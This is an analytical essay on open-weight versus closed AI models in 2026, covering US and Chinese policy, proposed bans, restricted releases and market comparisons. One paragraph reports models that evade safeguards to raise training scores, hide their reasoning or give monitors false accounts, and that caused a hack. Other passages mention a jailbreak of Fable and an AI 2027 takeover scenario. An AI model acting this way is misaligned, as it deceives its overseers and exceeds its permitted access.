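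The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting on the debate that followed. Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, spent weeks considering options that included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with Chinese open-model developers. OpenAI and Anthropic argued for restrictions on national security grounds. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta argued against them, partly because they feared the two closed developers would lock in their lead. A former Commerce official, Christopher Padilla, called the debate a "cage fight" that was mostly about money. The administration dropped the idea for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive.

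Industry officials also expected no hard measures before Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit in September. Even the House committee, which wants tougher action, concedes that American companies had no domestic open model as good for the price. Opposing Chinese models does not always mean opposing open weights. OpenAI later signed an open letter against regulating open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

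In August, the White House issued a framework for reviewing new closed models but not open ones. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework relies on developers to volunteer their models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thought this could unintentionally help Chinese open-model companies.

Since then, most proposals have been about who uses Chinese models:

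- The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of Congress introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them.
- A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese developers, along with models that others derived from them by fine-tuning or distillation.
- In November, the Treasury and the White House were discussing a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb say on their websites that they use Chinese models.
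- Another bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

None of these would stop anyone from publishing weights. Zhou expects the first two, even before they become law, to discourage some companies that sell to the government from using Chinese models. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, an industry trade group, urged Congress to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

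Senate negotiators want a bill that could go further by giving Washington the power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If that power covered open-weight models, it would mainly affect American developers, whose models are weaker than the Chinese ones. It might also conflict with the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case they do.

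### Rules in China and Europe

The Economist reported in July that Beijing was considering ways to control foreigners' access to Chinese AI, possibly by restricting downloads of open weights by users outside China. No such rule had been reported by early December, and Chinese developers kept publishing weights through the autumn. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but mainly cover matters such as content control and intellectual property.

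China would lose much of the influence abroad that it has gained from its open models if it banned downloads. Peng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, was still arguing in October that open source is Europe's best chance in AI. Beijing might accept the loss of influence if Chinese models took a clear lead, or if they became good enough at hacking to threaten China itself.

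The European Union's AI Act exempts free and open-source general-purpose models from some of the paperwork required for closed ones, unless they pose what the law calls systemic risk. The law presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and developers of such models must test them and reduce the risks. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking each used less than half that amount, but newer and larger models may well exceed it. Moonshot's licence for K3 may also be too restrictive to count as free and open-source, so K3 could lose the exemption whatever its size.

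None of this forbids publication. Özcan and colleagues explain that because developers can't easily monitor open models after release, the EU's voluntary code of practice calls for them to build in safeguards beforehand and warn downstream users of the risks.

### Could a ban work?

Lambert writes in his list of bets in Interconnects that bans on open models are impossible to implement. Training a model near the frontier costs little compared with deploying AI at scale, so if the United States banned open models above a certain size, another country would train and publish them. The models would reach American users with less oversight than before.

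A ban by Washington alone would clearly not stop the release of strong open-weight models, since the best ones already come from abroad. It is less clear that a ban would fail if China joined in. On a generous count, about twenty companies could train a model within a year of the frontier. About a dozen are Chinese: the ten in the defence bill (DeepSeek, Baidu, Z.ai, Moonshot, 01.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Xiaomi), plus Meituan and ByteDance. Eight are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, xAI and Reflection AI. France's Mistral is perhaps the only strong candidate elsewhere. A third country could still pay for a model, but it would need thousands of advanced chips, and Washington controls exports of most of those. Few developers could therefore break a joint ban, though the two governments are a long way from agreeing to one.

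Both governments could also act after release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls still work once weights are public, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Hosting companies look like the best one, because most customers rent the largest open models from a host, and inspectors could check a few dozen large hosts far more easily than millions of downloads.

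A hosting ban would work well against ordinary American businesses, which have contracts and auditors and don't want to break the law. It would do little to stop hackers, who can rent servers abroad or run a smaller model themselves, so it would sharply reduce legitimate use but only slightly reduce misuse.

Such a ban would be less effective than it sounds. Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025, but it kept publishing models, which customers on Vercel's gateway then used heavily. The Entity List limits what Americans can send to a company, and a host that has already downloaded the weights may not need to send anything. Sanctions that forbade payments would hurt Moonshot more, because large hosts need an agreement with it before they can offer K3.

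Derived models are the other weak point. The defence bill covers models "substantially derived" from Chinese ones, but customers often fine-tune open models. Some sell the result under another name, as Cursor does with its Kimi-based Composer. An inspector can compare weights to show that one model is a lightly altered copy of another, but it is much harder to show that a developer distilled a model from a Chinese model's outputs. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could implement a ban on open weights at all.

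### How many suppliers would have to stop

A single company closing its models would make little difference. If Moonshot stopped publishing, one of its close competitors, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, would probably take the lead in open models within months. If each of the five main Chinese developers independently had a 30% chance of stopping in a given year, the chance that all five would stop that year would be 0.3⁵, or about one in 400.

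The chances aren't independent, though. An order from Beijing would stop all five companies at once, and a collapse in Chinese technology shares might stop four. If such an order had even a 5% annual chance, it would be about 20 times as likely to end Chinese releases as five separate company decisions.

If all the Chinese developers stopped releasing open models, Amazon's Ergo would become the best one, and at release it was nearly three times as far behind the closed frontier as Kimi K3.1 Pro was. Open models would still be good enough for routine work, but closed ones would win back some of the harder tasks. Premise 3 would fail completely only if Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Reflection AI also stopped, leaving only small models from Google, OpenAI and public consortia. In all, nine companies under two governments would have to stop, and at least three of the American ones have other businesses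 that could pay for the next model.

Even then, the existing models would still be available. If nobody released another strong open model after 3 December 2026, the best one would be about 15 months behind the closed frontier a year later, and the gap would then grow by a month every month. A company could keep using it to sort invoices for years, but one that uses it to write software would probably start paying for a closed model within months.

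## Whether the strongest systems will be reserved for companies and governments

Under premise 5, only large companies and governments will get to use the strongest closed systems. In 2026, developers and the US government limited several new models to chosen users or withdrew them, mostly for between 12 days and about two months. By December, anyone could pay to use Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest models Anthropic and OpenAI had on sale. Most of these limits therefore only delayed public access, but two have lasted longer. Anthropic still gives full help with hacking only to organisations it has vetted, and both companies have stronger models they have not released.

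### Six ways to reserve a model

| Method | Example from 2026 | Who goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens | People who need a lot of it and can't pay |
| Delay | OpenAI held GPT-5.6 Sol back from general users for 12 days | Everyone outside the first group, for a while |
| Vetting | Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations | Anyone without approval |
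| Nationality | A US directive barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Foreigners in principle, everyone in practice |
| Safeguards | Fable 5 passes requests about hacking to a weaker model | Criminals, but also people with a good reason to ask |
| Internal use | An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased Claude | Everyone but the developer |

Price excludes few people from occasional use. At Fable 5.1's list price, a 2,000-token question with a 1,000-token answer costs 7 cents. Price mainly limits how much people can use a model. A student and a bank can use the same one, but only the bank can afford to run a thousand copies all day.

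Restricting access to a model by nationality is hard without also affecting permitted users. US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even when that person works in Chicago. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that this could cover foreign staff who reach a controlled model only indirectly, for example through an agent that forwards their requests. Many companies probably can't tell which employee's request triggered a particular call to a model. Anthropic could not check its own customers' nationality in real time, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, so it switched the models off for everyone.

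Safeguards interfere least with ordinary customers. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a page on the personal wiki mythos.one, Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable refuses high-risk requests about hacking and the life sciences or hands them to a weaker Claude Opus model, while Mythos answers more of them for vetted users. Fable's restrictions barely affect a novelist but may severely limit a biologist. Anthropic has acknowledged that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad.

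### The limits of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it to roughly 50 Project Glasswing partners to look for flaws in important software. WaveSpeed lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that the software industry needed time to prepare (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but it hoped eventually to let its users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". By 2 June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

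On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a voluntary procedure for vetting new models. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, with the help of a classified test of the model's hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, which officials help choose. Earlier drafts had set the limit at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

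Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public usually gets a model only after the partners have had their turn, so the whole delay can be longer than 30 days. Press accounts often leave out this step and describe the 30 days as coming immediately before public release. The order also states that it should not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

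Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved users on 9 June. Three days later, it received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. Anthropic then disabled both for every customer. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details, but that officials seemed to have learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

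Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed Amazon's analysis of the research on Fable and also found no risk that other public models didn't pose. He told reporters that almost nobody in the security industry believed the action had a factual basis.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June but, at the administration's request, gave it to only about 20 customers that officials had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users" and should not become the long-term default. On the same day, the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" but kept Fable offline (Fortune, 2026). For the next four days, approved organisations could use Mythos 5, which had looser safeguards,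 while the public could not use Fable, the safer version.

The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fortune reported that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide. On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

Officials kept their influence over who got the restricted models. By mid-July, the government had to approve the partner lists of both Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. In August the administration finished the detailed framework that the June order had called for, but did not publish it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026) and a month later (Conner,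 *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

On 30 September, Google also restricted its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a limited group for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) reported on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their newest internal models could be released safely. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and even whether to train new ones. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security and might hold back again, even if doing so hurt the company.

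### Delay or lasting exclusion

| Model | Limit began | Who could use it | What ended the limit | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class | 63 days |
| Fable 5 | 12 June | No customers | The government lifted its export controls | 18 days |
| Mythos 5 | 12 June | No customers for two weeks, then a small group | Nothing yet: Mythos 5.1 was also for vetted users only | Since April, for Mythos models as a whole |
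| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | About 20 customers | The government cleared a broad launch | 12 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | A limited group | Google described the limit as temporary | Open-ended when announced |

New models reached users in roughly the staged order that Leicht predicted in May, but the public waited less than the few months he expected. The wait was about nine weeks for the first Mythos-class model and under two weeks for GPT-5.6.

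The limit on hacking help has lasted longer, but open-weight developers have reduced its effect. According to Tunguz, Z.ai released its flagship GLM-5.3 on 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers thought GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. Z.ai's licence requires hosts with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review before using the model commercially, but people who download the weights face no such check.

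Anthropic still reserves newer Mythos models for vetted users, which keeps them some months ahead in hacking ability. With each release, the hacking tools available to organisations without approval also improve beyond those of April 2026.

The unreleased models might stay reserved for longer. Mills's sources describe them as far more powerful than anything on sale. The sources are anonymous, however, and employees who object to a release may be more willing to talk to a reporter than those who don't. Neither company has announced that it will stop releasing frontier models, and both put new ones on sale that autumn. If a developer kept a finished model to itself for more than about six months and released nothing comparable, that would be much stronger evidence for premise 5 than anything that happened in 2026.

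The law also makes permanent government limits on access difficult. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that government restrictions on API access to a model, or on the release of an open one, would be an administrative prior restraint, meaning a government bar on expression before it takes place. US courts rarely accept such restraints. A voluntary scheme avoids much of this problem because a company that agrees to wait has no order to challenge.

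### Reasons to sell widely

Developers need the revenue from selling their best models widely. Anthropic has about $70 billion of purchases and leases due in the twelve months after September. If it sold its best model only to the 200 or so organisations in Glasswing and had no other income, each would have to pay about $350 million a year to cover that. A few customers do spend on this scale. Anthropic's five largest accounts brought in an average of more than $1 billion each in the first nine months of 2026. But a foundation that maintains free software couldn't pay that much. Dean Ball similarly objects that a hundred approved companies can't justify $100 billion data centres.

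Competition also pushes developers towards early release. If Anthropic keeps a model back and OpenAI sells an equally good one, customers will move to OpenAI. A government limit that covers every American developer removes this pressure between them, but they still face competition from China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on release could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad.

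Open models also make it expensive to delay a closed model's release. Suppose open-weight developers can match a closed model five months after it is finished. If the closed model's developer spends two of those months on vetting and a partner phase, it has three left to sell the model before people can download an equivalent, and if vetting takes all five, it has none. This is the main reason to expect general limits on access to stay short as long as open models trail by months rather than years.

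### Reasons to withhold

Misuse is the reason developers give most often for restricting their strongest models. A model that found thousands of flaws for Glasswing's partners could have found the same flaws for criminals. More recently, researchers have also worried about whether they can control the models. Mills's sources describe models that get around their safeguards to earn a higher score in training. Some of the most advanced ones hide their reasoning or write a false account of it for the people monitoring them. Unreleased models have already caused serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe.

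Developers also have commercial reasons to hold back their strongest systems. Nobody can distill a model they can't query, and computing power that isn't serving customers can be used for research. In Interconnects, Lambert forecasts late API releases for both reasons, and because developers want to focus on the uses with the highest margins. A developer can also refuse to serve a rival. Tunguz gives the example of OpenAI, which cited earlier breaches of contract when it ended Cursor's API access in November, after SpaceX bought Cursor. He concludes that access has become scarcer than money at the frontier. For most buyers that seems premature, since two of the three strongest American developers were selling their newest public models to anyone with a credit card.

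A developer might also earn more by using a system than by renting it out. Suppose it can rent out a block of computing power with its model for $100 million a year. Using that block for its own projects makes sense only if they would bring in more. Customers will pay up to what they can earn with the model. If nobody else has an equal model, the developer therefore gains by keeping it only where it could earn more with the model than customers could. At present that is rare, because the developer lacks a bank's knowledge of its clients or a manufacturer's knowledge of its machines. Competition weakens the case for renting because it pushes the rent below what the model is worth to customers.

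The best-known uses of internal models so far have been in mathematics. Besides the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of problems. Such results bring prestige but little direct income. AI research is the important exception, since a model that helps build its successor may be worth more to its developer than to any customer.

Developers could also sell what a model makes while keeping the model itself. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) reports that some people expect Anthropic and OpenAI to offer outside access through products for particular kinds of work, such as science or business software, without wider access to the model's abilities. A drug company might be able to ask such a product for candidate molecules but not for a computer virus. The developer would still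 earn money, and distillers would learn less. Premise 5 would then be true of the model, but a small company could still buy its results. This seems more likely than a market where only large companies and governments are customers.

### If a system became superintelligent

A superintelligent system would far surpass the best human experts in virtually every field. Mills reports that the internal models of late 2026 had not reached this threshold, although recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. Such a system would change its developer's incentives to sell it, because it could learn a bank's or a factory's business for itself and the developer would no longer need customers for their expertise. Premise 5 is most plausible in this case, but only if the developer's lead lasts.

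*AI 2027*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known picture of how the strongest systems could be reserved for companies and governments. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its strongest models for its own AI research and sells the public a weaker one. China steals an earlier model. AI systems that do research soon improve themselves faster than people can follow. In one ending, the race with China continues and humanity dies out. In the other, the company slows down, and the public gets access to superintelligent AI in mid-2028.

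*It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”* objects that *AI 2027* hardly mentions open models. It cites a scene in the scenario, set in February 2028, in which a model describes how to build "mirror life", an organism made of mirror-image molecules that might destroy the biosphere. If open models trail by a year, as the critic assumed in 2025, almost anyone could get the same instructions by February 2029. The critic asks why the scenario shows developers terrified by this system in 2028 but doesn't mention that people with no safeguards could run an equally capable one a year later. The critic also thinks a slowdown would make this worse, because weaker but still dangerous models would spread while the world waited longer for a superintelligence that could police such threats.

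Kokotajlo replied in the comments that the leader would by then have an "army of superintelligences" working in the economy and the military. With access to American intelligence data, it would probably find any group building a biological weapon, and if an attack happened, it would know how to limit the damage. He argued that anyone a year behind would be irrelevant during an intelligence explosion, when each improvement in AI speeds up the research that leads to the next. He added that he wasn't confident, and that his conclusion depended on how fast AI improved itself.

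#### Whether a lead of months could be decisive

The arithmetic supports Kokotajlo if he is right about speed. If AI made closed developers' research ten times as fast, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now. An open model three months behind would then be like a 2024 model competing with one from late 2026. Lambert, however, thinks it is exaggerated to claim that self-improvement will give closed developers an unassailable lead. The evidence up to December 2026 fits Lambert's view better, since in October Google DeepMind measured no significant speed-up in its own progress.

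A company or government with a lead in ability would also need time to turn it into control over rivals, because some of the work happens outside the computer. Glasswing is a small example. Its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in under two months, but people have to check and repair each flaw and install the fix. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. A superintelligent system might write and test the patches too, but it would still need thousands of organisations to give it access, unless it took access without permission.

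A company can also hold a decisive lead only if no rival is close behind. Anthropic and OpenAI have released models of similar strength within weeks of each other all year, and their unreleased models seem to be close as well. If two companies reached superintelligence a month apart, each would have some reason to sell access before the other did, but they would also have some reason to agree with each other, or with the government, not to sell it at all.

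#### Whether governments would allow open models to follow

Reserving a superintelligent system for companies and governments would achieve little if an equally capable open model appeared on Hugging Face a few months later. The White House's review framework covers closed models but not open ones, so in its current form it could delay public access but not prevent it. A government that believed an open model could help anyone start a pandemic would have far stronger reasons to act than the US government had in the summer of 2026. Because the best open models are Chinese, it would need China to agree to restrict them, or some way to force it to.

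In the version of his scenario where the race continues, Kokotajlo expects the leading company to strike first at any terrorist group or company that seems to pose a real threat, though he thinks few would. He also thinks developers might not publish such a model, given the obvious risks. He is probably right about some of them, but each developer compares its model with what is already public, and one careless release would end the exclusion. The exclusion would therefore last only if open models fell much further behind or the two governments agreed to stop them. Such an agreement would also mean that premise 3 no longer held.

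#### Whether secrecy could hold

A developer that keeps a model to itself prevents others from distilling it, but information would still leak in other ways. Mills found more than two dozen people willing to describe confidential debates about secret models, and researchers who change jobs take ideas with them. Mark and Scher conclude that a government order classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, so officials would struggle to impose secrecy on unwilling researchers.

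Whether the strongest systems will be reserved for companies and governments depends heavily on how much the last step to superintelligence costs. A reader of the critique of *AI 2027* pointed out that giant training runs need buildings full of chips, which governments can find. But teaching a model to reason can cost far less. A small team spent about $4,500 training a tiny model to compete with leading ones at high-school mathematics. If a published idea ever let people improve an existing open model as cheaply in every field, no government could find everyone trying it. The mathematics model was poor at everything else, however, so it is better evidence that narrow skills can spread cheaply than that general ability can.

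The cryptography findings of December 2026 were a test of how AI companies handle secrecy. On 5 December, in a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had told the US government before the public. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They judged that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both moved their own switch to those standards up to the first half of 2027.

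According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026), the NSA had three days earlier urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up their own switch. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. This is the clearest case so far of governments benefiting from the strongest systems before anyone else. They received a finding rather than the models, and few people would want a company to publish such a finding at once.

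The companies' secrecy may not last long. Two of them found weaknesses separately, so a third could too, and everyone now knows there is something to look for. The Financial Times soon reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026). That reassures banks but narrows the search for anyone trying to repeat the discovery. If open models reach the same ability some months after the closed ones, the secrecy will have given organisations those months to change standards, which will help a lot if they use the time.

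### The dispute over restriction

People who fear concentrated power see the government as one of its two possible holders. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the executive order had in practice created involuntary licensing, and that the limits on Fable and GPT-5.6 proved it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* came to the same view from the left. It notes that the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic ten days after the president signed an order disclaiming any such power, and that OpenAI agreed to a limit two weeks later. A company that had seen the government act against a competitor could hardly treat the next request as optional.

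The think tank gives hypothetical examples of what could go wrong. An administration could name its own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other party's. It could approve a company in which the president's family had invested and hold back that company's rival. It could also demand that a model give certain political answers. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate Pentagon decision to label the company a security risk. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that a government able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions of any kind. It compares this to Beijing's veto over the AI products that Chinese citizens may use.

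A developer could also keep its best system for itself, and then competitors could not match it and independent researchers could not test it. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks. Anthropic itself told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". With wide release, many people can find a model's faults and no single company decides what it is for.

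Another argument for restriction is that a system that could help one person shut down hospitals or design a virus would give that person more power than most governments would want anyone to have. Laws and elections offer some control over officials and executives, but not over anonymous users. A limited release also lets defenders use a dangerous ability first. Mythos Preview is the best example, because its partners found many flaws and Anthropic then released a safer version within nine weeks. The argument is even stronger for a system that its own developers can't control, because selling it would multiply the number of people who give it tasks and tools and who could make a mistake.

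The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. The Center for American Progress accepts that the president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. It wants Congress to require public disclosure and court review, and perhaps to give itself the right to overrule the decision. It also concedes that another administration might have acted against Mythos in the same way. Anthropic, which the June directive hurt most, also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, objected mainly that there was "no law", "no process" and "no oversight".

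The events of 2026 give this common ground some support. The April limit on Mythos Preview had a clear purpose and gave defenders time. The June limit on Fable 5 is much harder to defend if Anthropic and Stamos are right that other public models could find the same flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol is in between, because OpenAI considered it below its own threshold for dangerous hacking ability but admitted some uncertainty. A published standard would let outsiders tell such cases apart, but only some companies can read the current rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large developers had seen the framework while open-source developers were largely left out, and that a coalition from both left and right wanted the White House to publish it.

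Conner notes that it is also unclear whether the framework prevents American developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch, and the US briefed Britain on the cryptography findings, but users in the Philippines lost Fable without warning. If Washington keeps control over the strongest systems, access among governments may be limited to the US and a few close allies.

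## What earlier technologies, forecasts and markets suggest

The market for AI models is only a few years old, so people who forecast it often reason from older markets. Karpathy compared closed models to Windows and macOS and open ones to Linux. Lambert compared people who pay for the best coding agents to iPhone buyers. In older markets, open software took most of the volume wherever engineers or device makers chose it, but the profits mostly went to companies selling something else. Dated forecasts and financial markets offer weaker evidence, because few forecasts about open models give a date, and bond and share prices are a poor guide to which models people use.

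### Windows, macOS and Linux

Linux is an operating system whose source code anyone may use, change and pass on. According to the transcript on Versolexis, Karpathy said that it "runs on the vast majority of computers" because the industry wants a common open platform. Linux does run on most servers, but not on most desktops.

Windows had 76.4% of desktop use in September 2026, Apple about 16.8% and Linux 4.5%, according to figures from the analytics firm StatCounter that Galov reports in *Mobile and Desktop Operating Systems Market Share*. StatCounter estimates these shares from page views, and in mid-2026 it classified so much traffic as "Unknown" that Windows briefly seemed to fall below 60%. Langner (2026), in *LinuxPULSE*, compares StatCounter with a survey of players on the games platform Steam and a count of Firefox users. Their averages for September to November put Linux between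 3.7% and 6.7%. Linux's share is well up from roughly 1.6% in 2019, but after more than three decades the free system still runs on only about one desktop in twenty.

On servers the result is the reverse. The Unix family, which includes Linux, runs 92.0% of the websites whose operating system W3Techs can identify (*Usage statistics and market shares of operating systems for websites*, 2026), up from 67.2% in January 2015 (*Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of operating systems for websites*, 2026). Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs an AI insurance business, writes in *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* (2026) that Linux also runs around 90% of public cloud infrastructure and every supercomputer on the TOP500 list.

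Linux is free on both personal computers and servers, so price can't explain the difference in how widely it's used. Most people use whatever system came with their computer, and replacing it means finding new programs and fixing whatever breaks. People who run servers choose software for thousands of machines at once, save a licence fee on each, and know how to repair it. Programmers fall in between. In a 2025 survey that Galov cites, 16.7% of professional developers used Linux directly at work and 16.8% ran it inside Windows (they could give more than one answer).

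AI use in 2026 looks much the same. Open models process most of the tokens on routers, where engineers choose the model, while consumers mostly use the closed products of a few large companies. If the pattern holds, open models will spread through automated business systems but gain little ground in chat apps, unless the companies that own those apps adopt them.

Nobody can neatly divide desktop revenue by operating system, because Apple includes macOS in the price of a Mac and most Linux users pay nothing. On servers, it is easier to see that cloud companies earned money from Linux while sellers of the software it replaced lost ground. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, by Marco Taboga of the Bank of Italy, describes how Microsoft went from being openly hostile to Linux to selling it on its own cloud. Amazon built a cloud business around open-source software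 it didn't own, and Oracle bought the developer of MySQL, a free rival to its main database. Windows fell from 32.8% of websites to 8.3% over the same eleven years.

Linux won most of the volume on servers, but no closed operating system kept a lucrative top tier there, so this history fits only half of the bifurcation argument. The equivalent in AI would be hosts, cloud companies and chipmakers earning most of the money while closed developers lose their premium. That is closer to Gradient Flow's forecast than to Karpathy's.

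### iPhone and Android

Smartphones fit the argument better. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) gives Android 74% of phones sold worldwide, the iPhone 21%, and Huawei's HarmonyOS 5%. Phone makers took in a record $109 billion in the second quarter, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). Apple had 49% of that revenue on 21% of shipments, as 9to5Mac reported from the same firm's data. TechInsights' *Value Share* (2026), which uses wholesale prices, puts Apple's share of revenue at 53% in the first quarter.

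The average iPhone sold for $946 and the average phone of any kind for $400, so the average phone from another maker sold for about $255, or 27% of the iPhone's price. Tokens from open models are even cheaper relative to those from closed models. If they cost 27% as much, OpenRouter's customers would have spent about half of their money on open models in late November, but they spent about a quarter.

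| Market | Open system | Its share of volume | Its share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktops, September 2026 | Linux | 4.5% of page views | No clear figure |
| Websites, September 2026 | Unix family, including Linux | 92% of sites | No clear figure |
| Smartphones, second quarter of 2026 | All phones except iPhones | 79% of shipments | 51% |
| OpenRouter, late November 2026 | Open-weight models | 78% of tokens | Just over 25% |

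The smartphone split also varies widely by country. In the third quarter of 2026, the iPhone had 54% of sales in the United States and 8% in India. AI use could divide the same way, with closed models ahead among rich companies and countries and far behind elsewhere, so a world average would describe neither group.

Android is only partly open, though. Its core code is public, but Google's app store, search and other services are not, and Ramakrishnan points out that Google earns its money from those. US sanctions cut Huawei off from Google's services in 2019. It could still use Android's public code, but its phones sold badly abroad without Google's apps, and it went on to build HarmonyOS, which now has 22% of sales in China and very little of the market elsewhere. A company that builds on open weights could have the same problem if someone else owns the tools around the model.

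The 49% that Apple earns compares one maker's phones with everyone else's, not closed software with open software. Both Apple and Google make their profits from products they keep closed.

### Where these comparisons break down

Linux improves because a programmer who finds a fault can write a fix, and the maintainers can add it to the code everyone uses. Open-weight models don't improve this way. In software, forking means taking the code in a new direction, but Ramakrishnan writes that "forking" a model usually means fine-tuning, compressing or renaming it. If one person fine-tunes a model on legal contracts and another fine-tunes it on medicine, there is no routine way to combine their gains. Developers have adapted Alibaba's Qwen many thousands of times, but the next Qwen still depends on Alibaba paying for another training run.

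Those runs are expensive. Taboga cites an estimate of $170 million for the computing power used to train Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. DeepSeek reported only $5.6 million for the model underneath R1, but that figure left out earlier research and failed experiments, and analysts doubted it. Linux could continue without any one of its corporate backers, whereas an open-weight family stops improving when its developer stops funding it. Ramakrishnan concludes that open weights decentralise running models but not developing them. This seems right, and it makes premise 3 the weakest part of the Linux comparison.

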